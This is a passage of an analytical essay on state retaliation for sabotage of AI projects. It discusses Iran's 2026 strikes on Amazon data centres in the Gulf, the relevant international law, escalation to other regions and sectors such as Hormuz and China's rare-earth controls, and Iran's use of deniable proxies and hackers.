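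Just after the strike, Tajrishi said that Iranian forces would give the necessary reply in the field, and he later said that the universities would answer in the field of science and knowledge. Iran attacked Amazon again, but it did not mention the university among the reasons it gave that summer. The obvious targets for a strike on an equivalent American project were in the United States, and Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers* points out that Iran cannot reach American soil with the weapons it used in the Gulf.

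### Bahrain again

AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, clusters of one or more data centres, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. One Bahrain zone suffered damage in March. After disruption to a second in April, the whole Bahrain region became unavailable, according to an AWS account that Reuters obtained and The Times of Israel carried in *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

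Egypt Independent refers to an "initial" attack on the Bahrain data centre on 30 April. That can't have been the first damage, since AWS reported some in March. The date is also three weeks after the ceasefire began. CNN mentions it in connection with AWS's public status page, so it may be the date of a notice there. AWS's account gives only the month.

Fighting resumed on 8 July. On 21 July the IRGC announced that it had fired several cruise missiles at Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) reports that the IRGC claimed to have destroyed the site and that nobody could independently verify this. *IRGC Attacks Amazon’s Bahrain Data Center to Retaliate for US Strikes* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the IRGC as claiming only "significant damage". CNN later reported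 that satellite images showed extensive damage, which supports at least the weaker claim. Amazon's Bahrain region had been unavailable since April, so the missiles can't have interrupted much service, though they may have ruined equipment that Amazon still hoped to recover.

Sources also differ on why Iran did it. Trend's *Iran's IRGC reports strike on U.S. company's data center in Bahrain* quotes an IRGC statement that presents the attack as a response to American air strikes on Darkhovin, a nuclear power plant under construction. CNN cites an Iranian post on Telegram that instead gives the reason as Amazon's provision of cloud services for American military intelligence. These reasons are compatible. The strikes on Darkhovin may explain why Iran attacked that week, and Amazon's military contracts may explain why it chose Amazon. This is the clearest case of a state announcing a strike on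 a data centre as retaliation, but it was not retaliation in kind, because Iran had lost part of a nuclear plant rather than a data centre.

CNN counted at least five data centres attacked by one side or the other. These may be the two in the UAE, the one in Bahrain, Bank Sepah's and Sharif's, but ifeng's *美伊战事新变化* (2026), a Chinese summary of the CNN report, confirms only that a Tehran bank's data centre was among them. The true number could be higher, because AWS says the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones.

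### What Iran achieved

The strikes' effect on American military computing is unknown. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, and Kahn cites reports that the military used the Claude model there to make intelligence assessments and identify targets during the war. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites it hit on 1 March were doing any military work, and cloud customers can move much of their work to another region. RUSI therefore sees the strikes mostly as a message to companies that support the American military.

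The commercial damage was serious and lasted for months. In an undated statement, *AWS Bahrain Region disrupted by ongoing conflict*, Amazon asks customers in the affected regions to keep moving their work elsewhere and says many had already done so. On 15 September AWS reported that it still could not restore access to its Bahrain region or one of its three zones in the UAE. It said the Bahrain damage exceeded what its services "are designed to withstand", and that it had exhausted every option for recovering whatever customers had not moved in time. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, describes the data loss as permanent. AWS was replacing equipment in the UAE and promised a further update on Bahrain in early 2027.

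Egypt Independent reports that the price of insuring data centres was rising steeply, some insurers did not want certain risks at all, and some of their clients were reconsidering projects. The effect on investment is less clear. Tiền Phong's *Tham vọng lớn của vùng Vịnh mắc kẹt giữa làn đạn Iran* cites Frederic Schneider of the Middle East Council on Global Affairs, who thinks the Gulf states will find it harder to become a global technology hub but could still become a regional one. Natasha Ahmed of the Atlantic Council expects the Gulf states' sovereign wealth funds to keep attracting the leading technology companies despite the security worries. The UAE is revising its plans for a major AI campus but has not cancelled it.

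Much of this harm fell on the Gulf states rather than the United States, which Iran may have partly intended. RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to impose costs on America's allies and damage their reputation as safe places to invest, as it also did by attacking their oil facilities and airports. RUSI also considers American technology companies a tempting target because they drive much of the growth in the US stock market. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington, which it says made investment in these sites a "loyalty test" and then gave them a military use. On either account, Iran was trying to make the war expensive rather than to catch up in AI.

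The strikes therefore provide very little evidence of how an attack would affect frontier training. The reports of Amazon's losses describe customers' services and data, and none mentions a frontier training run. Such a run needs tens of thousands of chips working closely together, so its owner couldn't move it to another region as easily as a bank moves its payment system, unless a similar cluster was free. In that respect, Amazon's experience may understate the harm. But a recent copy of the model, stored elsewhere, would limit the loss, as it would after a corrupted run.

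### Rezaei's threat

By the autumn Iran was using the threat of such attacks to deter the United States from returning to full-scale war. On 14 October the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported a warning that further American attacks could endanger data centres, AI facilities and undersea cables (*Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia*, 2026). Six weeks later the semi-official agency Mehr published an AI-generated video of drones attacking the headquarters of Amazon and Microsoft, according to The Daily Jagran's *Iran Threatens US-Linked AI Hubs In Middle East* (2026).

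Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, then made the threat in person, in an interview that CNN published on 29 November. He said that if President Trump resumed the war, Iran could strike the data centres that American companies were building in the region and set off an economic crisis worse than the one in 1929. He said America's economic heart now lay "right under our feet". He did not name a site or say that anyone had ordered an attack.

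Announcing a reply in advance has an advantage over secret sabotage, because the other side knows the consequences before it acts and is unlikely to mistake the reply for an unrelated attack. But it also gives companies time to move their customers and governments time to strengthen their defences. Rezaei also left it unclear what would trigger the reply. The occasional American strikes were still going on when he spoke, so he was presumably threatening to answer something bigger, but he did not say how much bigger.

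The threatened damage was also much less than he claimed. Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf* reports that about half a dozen analysts consulted by CNN think extensive and sustained attacks would badly hurt the regional economies but leave the American economy largely unharmed. The six Gulf monarchies have about 115 data centres between them. Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* cites an International Energy Agency forecast that the United States alone will account for about half of the world market by 2030. If Iran destroyed every unfinished American site in the Gulf, it would still barely affect the models that American companies are training at home.

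The threat might work indirectly, if Gulf governments that stand to lose their investments press Washington not to restart the war. American voters may be harder to frighten. IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (2026) reports that social media users replied by suggesting data centres in their own communities as targets. They were mostly joking, but voters had favoured restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests in the November elections.

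It is too early to judge whether the threat has deterred anything. According to IBTimes UK, Trump said earlier in November that he was "highly unlikely" to need to order a return to war, but that was before the interview. In the first days of December, there were no reports of a new attack on a data centre.

### What the law allows

Article 51 of the United Nations Charter permits a state to use force in self-defence after an armed attack, but international law gives it no general right to retaliate in kind. A missile strike that wrecked a data centre would probably count as an armed attack. Governments disagree about when a cyber operation qualifies, but corrupting a training run without causing physical damage probably would not. Force used in self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate to ending the threat, so it would be hard to justify bombing a rival's data centre months later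 to offset lost progress. The law also forbids armed reprisals, meaning force used as punishment.

Short of using force, a victim state may take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful but are allowed because the other state broke the law first. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts such rules, set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The victim must act against the responsible state, aim to make it stop or repair the harm, keep the response proportionate to the injury, and make the effects reversible as far as possible. It should normally give notice, but can skip some formalities in an emergency.

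Reciprocal sabotage fits these conditions badly. A victim that corrupts the rival's model simply to restore the balance isn't trying to make the rival comply with anything, and the rival can't respond by complying if it never finds out about the sabotage. Temporarily cutting off the rival's access to a cloud service would be easier to defend, since the victim could turn it back on.

During a war, further rules limit which buildings a state may attack. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a military objective must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage. Iran, Israel and the United States have not ratified the protocol, but this definition is widely accepted as binding on everyone. The definition can cover a commercial data centre that also does military work. A state must still cancel a strike if the expected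 harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. For a data centre, that harm can include outages and lost data as well as deaths.

These rules count against Iran's explanations. The IRGC said it struck in March to find out what role the data centres played in supporting enemy forces, but an attacker is supposed to do everything feasible to check that before it fires. Revenge for Darkhovin would not make Amazon's building a lawful target either. Of the three explanations, only the claim that Amazon was serving American military intelligence could do so, and only if that work was running at that site or depended on it. The same test applies to the strikes on Bank Sepah and Sharif University. Paying soldiers' salaries is less closely linked to military action than processing intelligence is, and training Persian-language models is even less closely linked unless the armed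 forces were using them.

A missile that hits an American company's building in Bahrain is also a use of force against Bahrain, which could claim self-defence even if its government had no part in the conflict. Iran can reply that a state shares responsibility for aggression when it lets another state attack from its territory. That argument has some merit against a country that hosts American bases and allows strikes from them, but much less against one where a commercial data centre may have processed some military data without the government's knowledge. A host could try to protect itself by asking cloud companies to keep foreign military work out of ordinary commercial sites, but the companies don't publish their client lists or say where they run each client's work, so an enemy would have to rely on the host's assurance.

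## Widening the conflict to other regions and sectors

A state that cannot reach its attacker's data centres may still be able to reach the attacker's oil supplies, shipping or allies. Such horizontal escalation is appealing because it targets an adversary's weaknesses elsewhere and avoids its strengths, as The Japan Times (2019) explained in a sceptical commentary on American plans for war with China or Russia. The victim can respond in a field where it is stronger, rather than in AI, which the attacker chose because it expected to gain there.

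Retaliating in another region or sector does not directly change the balance of compute, so the victim has to hope that the damage will deter the next attack or that the attacker will offer something to end the retaliation.

### A refinery, an export ban and a blockade

Writers disagree about what counts as horizontal escalation. *Horizontal Escalation* (Fitzsimmons 2019), an article about deterring Russia, defines it only as the spread of a conflict to new places. A wider definition, which suits attacks on AI better, also includes spread to new sectors. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, adds that an action is escalation only if at least one side thinks it crosses a significant line.

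Suppose a state responds to a corrupted training run by bombing a refinery in a country allied with the attacker. This is horizontal escalation whether the term means spreading a conflict to new countries or to new sectors, and it is also far more violent than the original attack. The strategist Herman Kahn, who in 1965 distinguished widening a conflict from intensifying it, called a step that does both "compounding escalation".

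An export ban is harder to classify as horizontal escalation because nobody fires a weapon or crosses a border. Fitzsimmons excludes economic tools because they fit the concept poorly and governments would use them in almost any crisis. Under the wider definition, a ban imposed in response to sabotage is horizontal escalation, while one imposed in response to another export ban is closer to retaliation in kind.

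According to *Dangerous Thresholds*, blockading an enemy's homeland during a limited regional war could be vertical, horizontal and political escalation at once (political escalation means adopting more extreme aims or dropping restraints on conduct). A blockade also stops ships from countries outside the conflict. The study concludes that classifying escalation this way usually explains little, and that it is more useful to ask why a state escalated and whether it meant to.

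### Answering an invasion of Iran in Cuba

The American debate about widening a conflict to other regions began after the Iranian revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when officials feared that the Soviet Union would invade Iran and that American forces might be unable to stop it. Fitzsimmons describes a top-secret 1980 Pentagon paper that examined ten possible responses elsewhere, including strikes on Cuba, naval blockades and support for insurgents in Soviet client states. According to the paper, such a response could change Moscow's calculations, gain something to trade in a settlement, or draw Soviet forces away from Iran.

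Walter Slocombe, a senior Pentagon official, doubted that widening a conflict to other regions would work against the Soviet Union. He argued that Moscow would not care enough about the feasible options, such as a strike on Cuba, and that the United States could not rely on anything more serious, such as a Chinese attack on the Soviet Union, being feasible.

The Reagan administration took up the idea anyway. Its 1982 defence report said the prospect that the United States "might carry the war to other arenas" helped deter Soviet aggression. MERIP's *On the Beach* (1983) quotes the report applying this strategy to the Persian Gulf in particular. Officials named Cuba, Libya, Vietnam and Soviet Asia as possible places to hit back, and the Navy used the idea to argue for a larger fleet. After a few years the administration stopped mentioning the strategy.

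Joshua Epstein published the best-known critique in 1983. He identified four possible aims of a strike elsewhere: to punish, to take a "hostage" for bargaining, to seize something of value as compensation, or to distract the enemy. The first three depend on how much Moscow valued the target, which Washington did not know and which could change during a war. *Dangerous Thresholds* gives a similar reason for the idea's failure, that Moscow might barely mind losing its outlying interests if it was winning in Europe. Epstein also arrived at Slocombe's dilemma and pointed out that forces sent to a second theatre would be missing from the first.

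Fitzsimmons tested the idea again for a Russian invasion of a Baltic state. Strikes on Russian forces in Syria would be inexpensive and only modestly risky, but Russia had too little at stake there for the strikes to make it give up its conquest. A naval blockade would do more harm, but it would work slowly and hurt the whole population rather than target decision-makers. He still found such threats somewhat useful for deterring an attack and showing resolve.

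### How far the objections apply to sabotage

These critics were thinking about an invasion that was still under way. According to a passage posted by WestExec, a Washington consultancy, economic coercion takes a while to work, and the aggressor fortifies what it has taken in the meantime. The victim of a corrupted training run is under less time pressure, since it can no longer save the run and mainly wants to deter the next attack. But it has to act quickly if the attacker is only months away from a decisive lead.

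The objection about value is stronger if, as MAIM assumes, the attacker fears for its own survival. *Dangerous Thresholds* warns that an enemy with such high stakes will accept greater losses and respond less to threats of punishment. A government that believes it has just prevented its own subjugation will probably tolerate higher oil prices.

Third parties may also join the other side. Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to defeat Britain, but this brought the United States into the war against Germany. States sometimes want a third party to join. In 1991, Iraq fired missiles at Israel, hoping that drawing it in would improve Iraq's position in a war it was losing, but Israel stayed out. Each country harmed may have its own demands, which make a settlement harder to reach.

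### Abqaiq, 2019

The Washington Institute observes that after attacking an enemy directly, Iran generally either stood down or kept pushing back in other regions or domains by less escalatory means. The attack on Abqaiq, if Iran carried it out, was unusually bold.

On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit an oil-processing plant at Abqaiq in Saudi Arabia and an oilfield at Khurais. The attack cut Saudi oil production by about 5.7 million barrels a day, roughly half the country's output and 5 per cent of world supply. The Houthis, the Yemeni movement allied to Iran, claimed responsibility. The United States, Saudi Arabia and several European governments blamed Iran, which denied it. The apparent motive was retaliation for American sanctions, which had severely cut Iran's oil exports. If Iran was responsible and acted for that reason, it extended the conflict to another country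 while staying within the oil sector.

The price of oil rose by nearly 15 per cent in a day, then fell back as Saudi Arabia repaired the damage within weeks. The attack failed to get the sanctions on Iran lifted. President Trump instead added more and sent troops to Saudi Arabia, but he did not openly attack Iran. The attack may have had more effect on the Saudis, who later opened talks with Iran and restored relations in 2023. They had other reasons to do so, including the war in Yemen.

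### The Gulf states in 2026

Abqaiq lasted one morning. In the 2026 war Iran fired at its Arab neighbours for weeks, and the governments under attack counted what arrived:

| Country | Missiles | Drones | Counted up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 342 | 1,699 | 18 March |
| Kuwait | 237 | 445 | 10 March |
| Saudi Arabia | At least 38 | 435 | 18 March |
| Bahrain | 132 | 234 | 18 March |
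| Qatar | 203 | 87 | 18 March |
| Jordan | 204 missiles and drones together | | 14 March |

Iran said it was aiming at American bases and interests, but its missiles and drones also hit airports, hotels, homes, ports, refineries and power stations, as well as the data centres already described. Inside Story reported that Iran's foreign ministry called the barrages a legitimate response to all "hostile forces" in the region. This extended the blame well beyond the two countries that had attacked Iran. President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised to neighbouring countries, but the attacks continued.

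Ahram Online's *Inside the 'Escalation Trap'* uses the work of political scientist Robert Pape to explain Iran's campaign. A state facing a much stronger military seldom confronts it directly and instead looks for its opponent's weaker points. For Iran, those were the oil trade and the US partners that depend on it.

The defenders shot down most of what Iran fired. Jordan reported intercepting 187 of 204 missiles and drones. But interceptors are expensive and slow to replace. By late March, analysts at an American institute estimated that the UAE and Kuwait had used about three-quarters of their Patriot missiles, and Bahrain as much as 87 per cent. The few weapons that got through could do lasting harm. One strike shut an aluminium plant in Abu Dhabi that may need a year of repairs. Saudi Arabia's largest refinery, at Ras Tanura, recovered sooner and reopened on 13 March.

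Bahrain has suffered badly. AVDD's *Strait of Hormuz SITREP*, a newsletter that gathers press reports, cites a forecast that Bahrain's economy will shrink by 11.3 per cent this year. The UAE has already provided support worth $5.3 billion, and Bahrain is asking its other neighbours for more.

Iran may have hoped that the Gulf states would press Washington to stop. They had not asked for the war and at first urged diplomacy, but after about two weeks of attacks they began urging Washington not to stop until it had seriously weakened Iran's military. Hamzawy (2026) predicted this shift on 4 March in *Iran Is Pushing Its Neighbors Toward the United States*. About three weeks later, Cook (2026) argued in *The Gulf Didn't Want the Iran War* that the Gulf states now needed Trump to win it.

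The Gulf states were still reluctant to join the war openly. Saudi Arabia expelled Iranian defence officials, and the Wall Street Journal reported in May that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had secretly bombed targets in Iran. Secrecy let them hit back while leaving Iran room not to respond. Pakistan, which has a defence agreement with Saudi Arabia, sent fighter jets and 13,000 troops there after the April ceasefire. The objection about third parties was therefore largely right, although the Gulf states did not declare themselves belligerents. *The End of Managed Escalation in the Gulf* (Mason and Jalkebro, 2026) concludes that the region's old system of deterrence, which had kept conflict to covert strikes and proxies, no longer works as intended.

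### The Strait of Hormuz

Closing the strait hurt countries far outside the region. The price of Brent crude, the main international benchmark, passed $100 a barrel on 8 March and peaked at $126. By 21 April some 2,000 ships and 20,000 sailors were stuck in the Gulf. Iran gave importers a direct reason to distance themselves from Washington. It let ships from friendly countries through, including seven from Malaysia, and offered safer passage to any country that expelled the American and Israeli ambassadors.

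The effect on oil supplies faded. In mid-October, exports from the Middle East averaged more than 24 million barrels a day, slightly above the pre-war level. An estimated 14 million of those barrels came through Hormuz, about 82 per cent of the strait's pre-war flow, and the rest took other routes. AVDD puts Brent crude at about $87 a barrel on 24 November.

Ship-tracking figures seem to contradict this. International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* reports an average of 5.4 crossings a day in late November, against 84.8 before the crisis. That count covers only ships that broadcast their positions, and crews have often switched off their transponders to avoid attack. The US military says it has protected more than 4,000 commercial vessels on the route in recent months. A spokesman for Iran's Revolutionary Guard says the oil is coming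 from pipelines and strategic reserves instead. Both sides have reasons to exaggerate, but the fall in the oil price suggests a lot of oil is reaching buyers somehow. The route is still dangerous, and monitors counted 17 tankers struck in November.

### Whether the pressure moved Washington

Before the war, American commanders warned Trump that Iran might close the strait. He expected Iran to give in before closing it, and thought the military could reopen the strait if Iran closed it. Iran did close it, and he eventually responded with his own blockade.

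Some evidence points the other way. In May, Trump paused a naval mission to escort ships out of the Gulf, citing progress towards an agreement, and in June he accepted the memorandum that lifted the American blockade. The next day 25 commercial ships crossed the strait, more than five times the daily average in early June, according to MarineLink's *Oil Shipments Through Hormuz Pick Up on Back End of Ceasefire* (2026). High oil prices probably helped bring about the agreement, since they hurt American consumers as well as Gulf governments. Pressure from the Gulf governments is a less likely explanation, because they had mostly been asking for more force.

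The gain lasted about three weeks. Traffic fell again in July as the ceasefire broke down, and an analyst quoted in *Tanker transit through Strait of Hormuz plunges as US-Iran ceasefire fractures* (Nurmamat, 2026) warned that renewed fighting could make future ceasefires less credible. American forces resumed their strikes on Iran, and in September Iran was still firing missiles and drones at American bases in reply. By November Trump appeared to have given up on returning to full-scale war, according to UNN's *The Strait of Hormuz may remain a global problem*, which summarizes a Foreign Policy article. Washington was relying mainly on economic pressure instead, and a dollar now costs a record 3 million rials in Iranian exchange shops. The article suggests that this state of "neither war nor peace" may last another year or two.

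The Strait of Hormuz has become an obstacle to a settlement. Iran closed it in response to an attack, but in November its chief negotiator said that it would "never return" to its pre-war status, according to International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Latest*. Iran now wants to oversee the waterway with Oman and demands an end to fighting on all fronts. *Dangerous Thresholds* would class this as political escalation, because a means of pressure has become a war aim. Pape (2026) described the pattern in March in *Escalation trap visible in Gulf conflict*, arguing that actions meant to make an opponent back down can trigger retaliation that expands a war's scope, geography and stakes.

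A ruined training run might never provoke retaliation on this scale, but the war shows what can follow when a state closes a major trade route. Bystanders sided against Iran, and the oil market adapted.

### China's rare-earth controls

China has responded without force to measures against its chip industry. On 2 December 2024 the United States tightened its export controls on advanced chips and the machines used to make them. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, materials used in electronics and weapons.

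In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals needed for powerful magnets. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, mainly in reply to the tariffs. The October controls are better evidence of how China responds to chip restrictions. On 29 September the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on the list. On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths, on some foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese material, and on uses in advanced chips and military AI.

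Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. He then met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, and each government agreed to suspend its latest measure for a year. In three weeks China had obtained a concession on technology policy, more than Iran had won from Washington with missiles by December 2026. American factories needed the metals directly, so China did not need third parties to pass on the pressure. Both governments could also reverse their measures with a signature.

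But the main American controls on chips stayed in place, and China may have wanted leverage for the summit as much as a response to the blacklist. China's own controls also gave other governments a reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere, so the threat will weaken as those open. And China was responding to published American trade rules, whereas a state responding to secret sabotage may have to explain its ban without mentioning the sabotage.

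### What China or the United States might do after sabotage

As far as anyone knows, neither government has responded to the sabotage of an AI project by widening the conflict. Mineral controls are the only option below that either has used in their technology dispute. The others are conjecture, and any precedents for them come from different conflicts.

| Possible reply | Nearest precedent | Main drawback |
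|---|---|---|
| China restricts critical minerals | Its controls of 2024 and 2025, which answered trade measures | Buyers develop other suppliers |
| China puts pressure on Taiwan's chip exports (conjecture) | None | It could start a war over Taiwan |
| Either state damages undersea cables (conjecture) | Suspicious breaks near Taiwan and in the Baltic, with state responsibility mostly unproven | Other countries use the same cables, and the rival may think it was an accident |
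| The United States cuts major Chinese banks off from the dollar (conjecture) | The Western freeze on Russia's central bank reserves in 2022 | Severe harm to American trade and markets |
| The United States intercepts Chinese shipping (conjecture) | The 2026 blockade of Iran | China could treat it as an act of war |

The last option would be more effective against China than against Russia, which Fitzsimmons notes depends less on trade by sea. The United States also depends more on sea trade than Russia does, so China could respond in kind against American cargoes if it could reach them.

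Pressure on Taiwan that interrupted its chip exports would slow American AI projects directly, because Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. It would look like horizontal escalation but have an effect similar to reciprocal sabotage. It is also the only reply in the table that could do much to restore a lost position in AI. China's own technology companies want those chips too, but China would have less to lose than the United States because export controls already deny its companies many of the best ones.

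Retaliation in another region would also be very easy to misread. Beijing might intend a few weeks of ship inspections around Taiwan as a limited response to a ruined training run. If the American public had never heard about the training run, Washington would struggle to present the inspections as anything but the start of a blockade. *Dangerous Thresholds* advises governments to say beforehand which actions they would consider seriously escalatory. Both governments have said a good deal about Taiwan, but much less about what they would do if somebody corrupted an AI model.

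## Replies through proxies and deniable hackers

A government can use a proxy, such as a militia or a hacking group, to hurt its attacker without admitting responsibility. Missile strikes, blockades and export bans, by contrast, all reveal which government ordered them. Iran repeatedly used proxies this way in the years after Stuxnet, and its record is the best available evidence on whether a deniable reply can punish an attacker without provoking further retaliation.

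### Control and deniability

*Iran's Cyber Threat* (Anderson and Sadjadpour, 2018) describes links between governments and proxies that range from passive support to complete control. A government can also give its own hackers a false name. They aren't proxies in the strict sense, but they look much the same to the victim, who sees an unfamiliar group claiming responsibility.

| Who carries out the attack | Example | Sponsor's control | Deniability |
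|---|---|---|---|
| A state unit under a false name | Handala, a hacking persona that the United States attributes to Iran's intelligence ministry | Almost complete | Low once investigators link the name to the unit |
| Contractors | Two Iranian computer firms whose staff American prosecutors charged over attacks on banks | High over the targets, lower over what staff do on the side | Moderate, because payments and contracts leave traces |
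| An allied armed group | Hezbollah | Partial, since the group needs the sponsor's money but has aims of its own | Low for the alliance, higher for any single attack |
| Sympathisers who act unasked | Patriotic hackers who deface foreign websites | Almost none | High, because the government really didn't order the attack |

The sponsor has a principal–agent problem, because its proxies have different aims and it cannot fully observe their work. An ordinary employer can supervise more closely, but a state that wants deniability has more trouble doing so because every order, payment and progress report is evidence that an enemy might intercept.

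Iran's hackers show why supervision matters. According to Anderson and Sadjadpour, they worked in teams of no more than ten, at arm's length from the state, and mixed security work with criminal fraud and ordinary software jobs. In 2017 American prosecutors charged an Iranian with trying to extort money from the television company HBO, and alleged he had worked for the Iranian government against military targets. A sponsor can't easily take a hacker like this to court without admitting it hired him.

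An allied group is even harder to direct. *Hizballah and the Qods Force in Iran's Shadow War with the West* (Levitt, 2013) estimates that Iran gave Hezbollah $100 million to $200 million or more a year, and quotes an Israeli intelligence official who concluded in 2008 that the group still did not always do what Iran wanted.

A state can be blamed for attacks that sympathisers carried out without its knowledge. By the third day of the 2026 war, more than 60 groups of politically motivated hackers had claimed attacks, and American officials would have struggled to tell which had orders from Tehran.

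### Shamoon

Besides Stuxnet, Iran suffered an attack in April 2012, reportedly by Israel, that erased data at its oil ministry and national oil company. On 15 August a program called Shamoon did similar damage to Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, wiping files on about 30,000 computers (35,000 in some accounts) and replacing them with pictures of burning American flags.

Oil production continued because it ran on separate networks. AFP's *US thinks Iran behind cyberattack in Saudi* (2012) reported that Aramco had restored its main internal network within two weeks. Anderson and Sadjadpour put the eventual damage at hundreds of millions of dollars, but there are no official figures.

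A group called the Cutting Sword of Justice claimed responsibility for the 2012 Shamoon attack, as did others. Recorded Future's *Cyber Attacks in the Spin Cycle*, a security company's study of the press coverage, found that the media first attributed the attack to the Arab Youth Group and only later to Iran. According to CCDCOE's *Shamoon (2012)*, an entry in a legal database from a NATO-accredited research centre, nobody has identified or caught the attackers.

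The Intercept's *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* (2015) published a top-secret document in which NSA analysts blamed Iran for the attack on Aramco. They noted that Iran had suffered a similar attack on its own oil industry four months earlier and had shown that it could learn from attacks against it. This links Shamoon to the April attack, but the analysts were discussing how Iran acquired the technique and did not say why Iran used it. NBC News' *In cyberattack on Saudi firm, US sees Iran firing back* adds that Shamoon's creators called its erasing component "Wiper", the name researchers had given to the program used in Iran. That could be a deliberate message, but "wiper" is also an obvious name for a program that erases data.

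Iran had another motive. Press reports quoted by the blog emptywheel (2012) pointed out that Aramco was supplying customers who could no longer buy from Iran because of Western sanctions. Iran might therefore have wanted to hurt the company even if nobody had attacked Iranian computers. Most likely, the April attack prompted Shamoon and the sanctions made Aramco an attractive target. If so, Shamoon was a reply to the sabotage of Iran's oil industry, and Stuxnet was at most a minor motive. It hit Saudi Arabia, which few people suspected of either the April attack or Stuxnet.

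### The attacks on American banks

A group using the name Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters declared a campaign against American banks in September 2012. It used denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with so much traffic that customers cannot reach it. According to the Justice Department's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Seven Iranians*, the campaign had started quietly in about December 2011, and the attacks came almost weekly from September 2012 until May 2013. They hit 46 companies on more than 176 days and locked hundreds of thousands of customers out of their accounts.

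Prosecutors put the cost to the banks at tens of millions of dollars. Anderson and Sadjadpour repeat that figure but elsewhere give hundreds of millions. The banks improved their defences as the campaign went on, and a fourth phase in July 2013 had little visible effect.

In March 2016 the United States charged seven employees of two Iranian companies, ITSecTeam and Mersad, which it said the Revolutionary Guards sponsored. One of the accused allegedly received credit towards his compulsory military service for his hacking. If the allegations are true, the hackers had a fairly close relationship with the state.

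The evidence of motive is better than for Shamoon. In the document that The Intercept published, the NSA reported that intercepted communications showed the attacks were retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector, and that senior Iranian officials knew about them. But "activities" could include sanctions as well as sabotage. The United States was also cutting Iran's banks off from international finance, so disrupting American banks would have been a natural reply. The group itself said publicly that it was protesting an online video that insulted the Prophet Muhammad, and gave neither of these reasons.

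### Las Vegas Sands

The attack on the casino company Las Vegas Sands often appears in the same list, but it probably wasn't a reply to sabotage. In October 2013 its owner, Sheldon Adelson, suggested that the United States should use a nuclear weapon on Iran. On 10 February 2014 hackers wiped about three-quarters of the company's servers in Las Vegas, and recovery would cost $40 million, according to Tablet's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Sands admitted much less, saying in a filing quoted in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Iran hacked Sands operations, U.S. official says* that some data "may have been destroyed".

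James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, publicly blamed Iran a year later. In his *Opening Statement to Worldwide Threat Assessment Hearing* (2015), he said that the first two destructive cyberattacks by states on American soil came in 2014, starting with this one. His written testimony was more cautious, saying only that "Iranian actors" had been implicated, as emptywheel (2015) noticed. He also wrote that Iran probably valued its hackers as a means of "asymmetric but proportional retaliation against political foes". The Sands attack fits that description well, since it was a response to a political speech.

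### Bombs for diplomats and tourists

Iran was also planning killings, in a campaign that Levitt traces to January 2010, when a bomb in Tehran killed the physicist Masoud Ali Mohammadi. According to Israeli intelligence officials, Iran's leaders were furious and decided to revive attacks abroad. The Qods Force, the branch of the Revolutionary Guards that works with foreign allies, would target diplomats and other officials, and Hezbollah would target Israeli tourists.

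On 13 February 2012 a magnetic bomb on an Israeli embassy car in New Delhi wounded the defence attaché's wife, her driver and bystanders. Police in Tbilisi defused a similar bomb the same day. The next day, explosives went off in a house Iranians had rented in Bangkok, and one suspect lost both legs while trying to throw another bomb at the police. On 18 July a bomb on a bus at Burgas airport in Bulgaria killed five Israeli tourists and the Bulgarian driver. Thailand convicted two Iranians over the Bangkok explosion in 2013, and a Bulgarian court convicted two men in their absence over the Burgas bombing in 2020.

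Iran wanted these attacks to avenge its scientists, punish sabotage of its nuclear programme and convince its enemies that an open attack would bring terrorism in return. Hezbollah wanted revenge for its military commander Imad Mughniyah, who was assassinated in February 2008, and the Qods Force timed the February plots to fall near the anniversary of his death.

The bombs resembled the one that had killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, an official at Iran's main enrichment plant, in January 2012. His death may explain the choice of weapon, but it can't have prompted the plots, because Iranian agents had begun scouting targets in India and Thailand in April 2011. The plots look more like retaliation for killings than for broken centrifuges. An attack that ruined a training run without hurting anyone would be more like Stuxnet than like those assassinations, so the plots are weak evidence that such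 an attack would provoke bombings.

A sponsor may also coordinate its agents poorly. Levitt finds that Hezbollah prepared an attack in Bangkok, apparently without knowing that the Qods Force was preparing one there too. The Qods Force went ahead with its plan even after police arrested a Hezbollah operative in January 2012.

### Militias since 2024

Iraqi militias allied with Iran attacked American forces many times after the Gaza war began in October 2023. On 28 January 2024 one of their drones killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. Iran denied ordering the attack. Two days later Kataib Hezbollah, the militia Washington thought most likely responsible, announced it was suspending operations against American forces. The United States then struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, including some used by the Qods Force, but none in Iran.

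The United States had only occasionally struck back at the militias until their attacks killed people. A drone crew cannot control whether an attack kills anyone, and a sponsor in Tehran has even less control. The proxies still gave Iran some protection, because the United States bombed Iran's allies and its men abroad rather than Iran itself.

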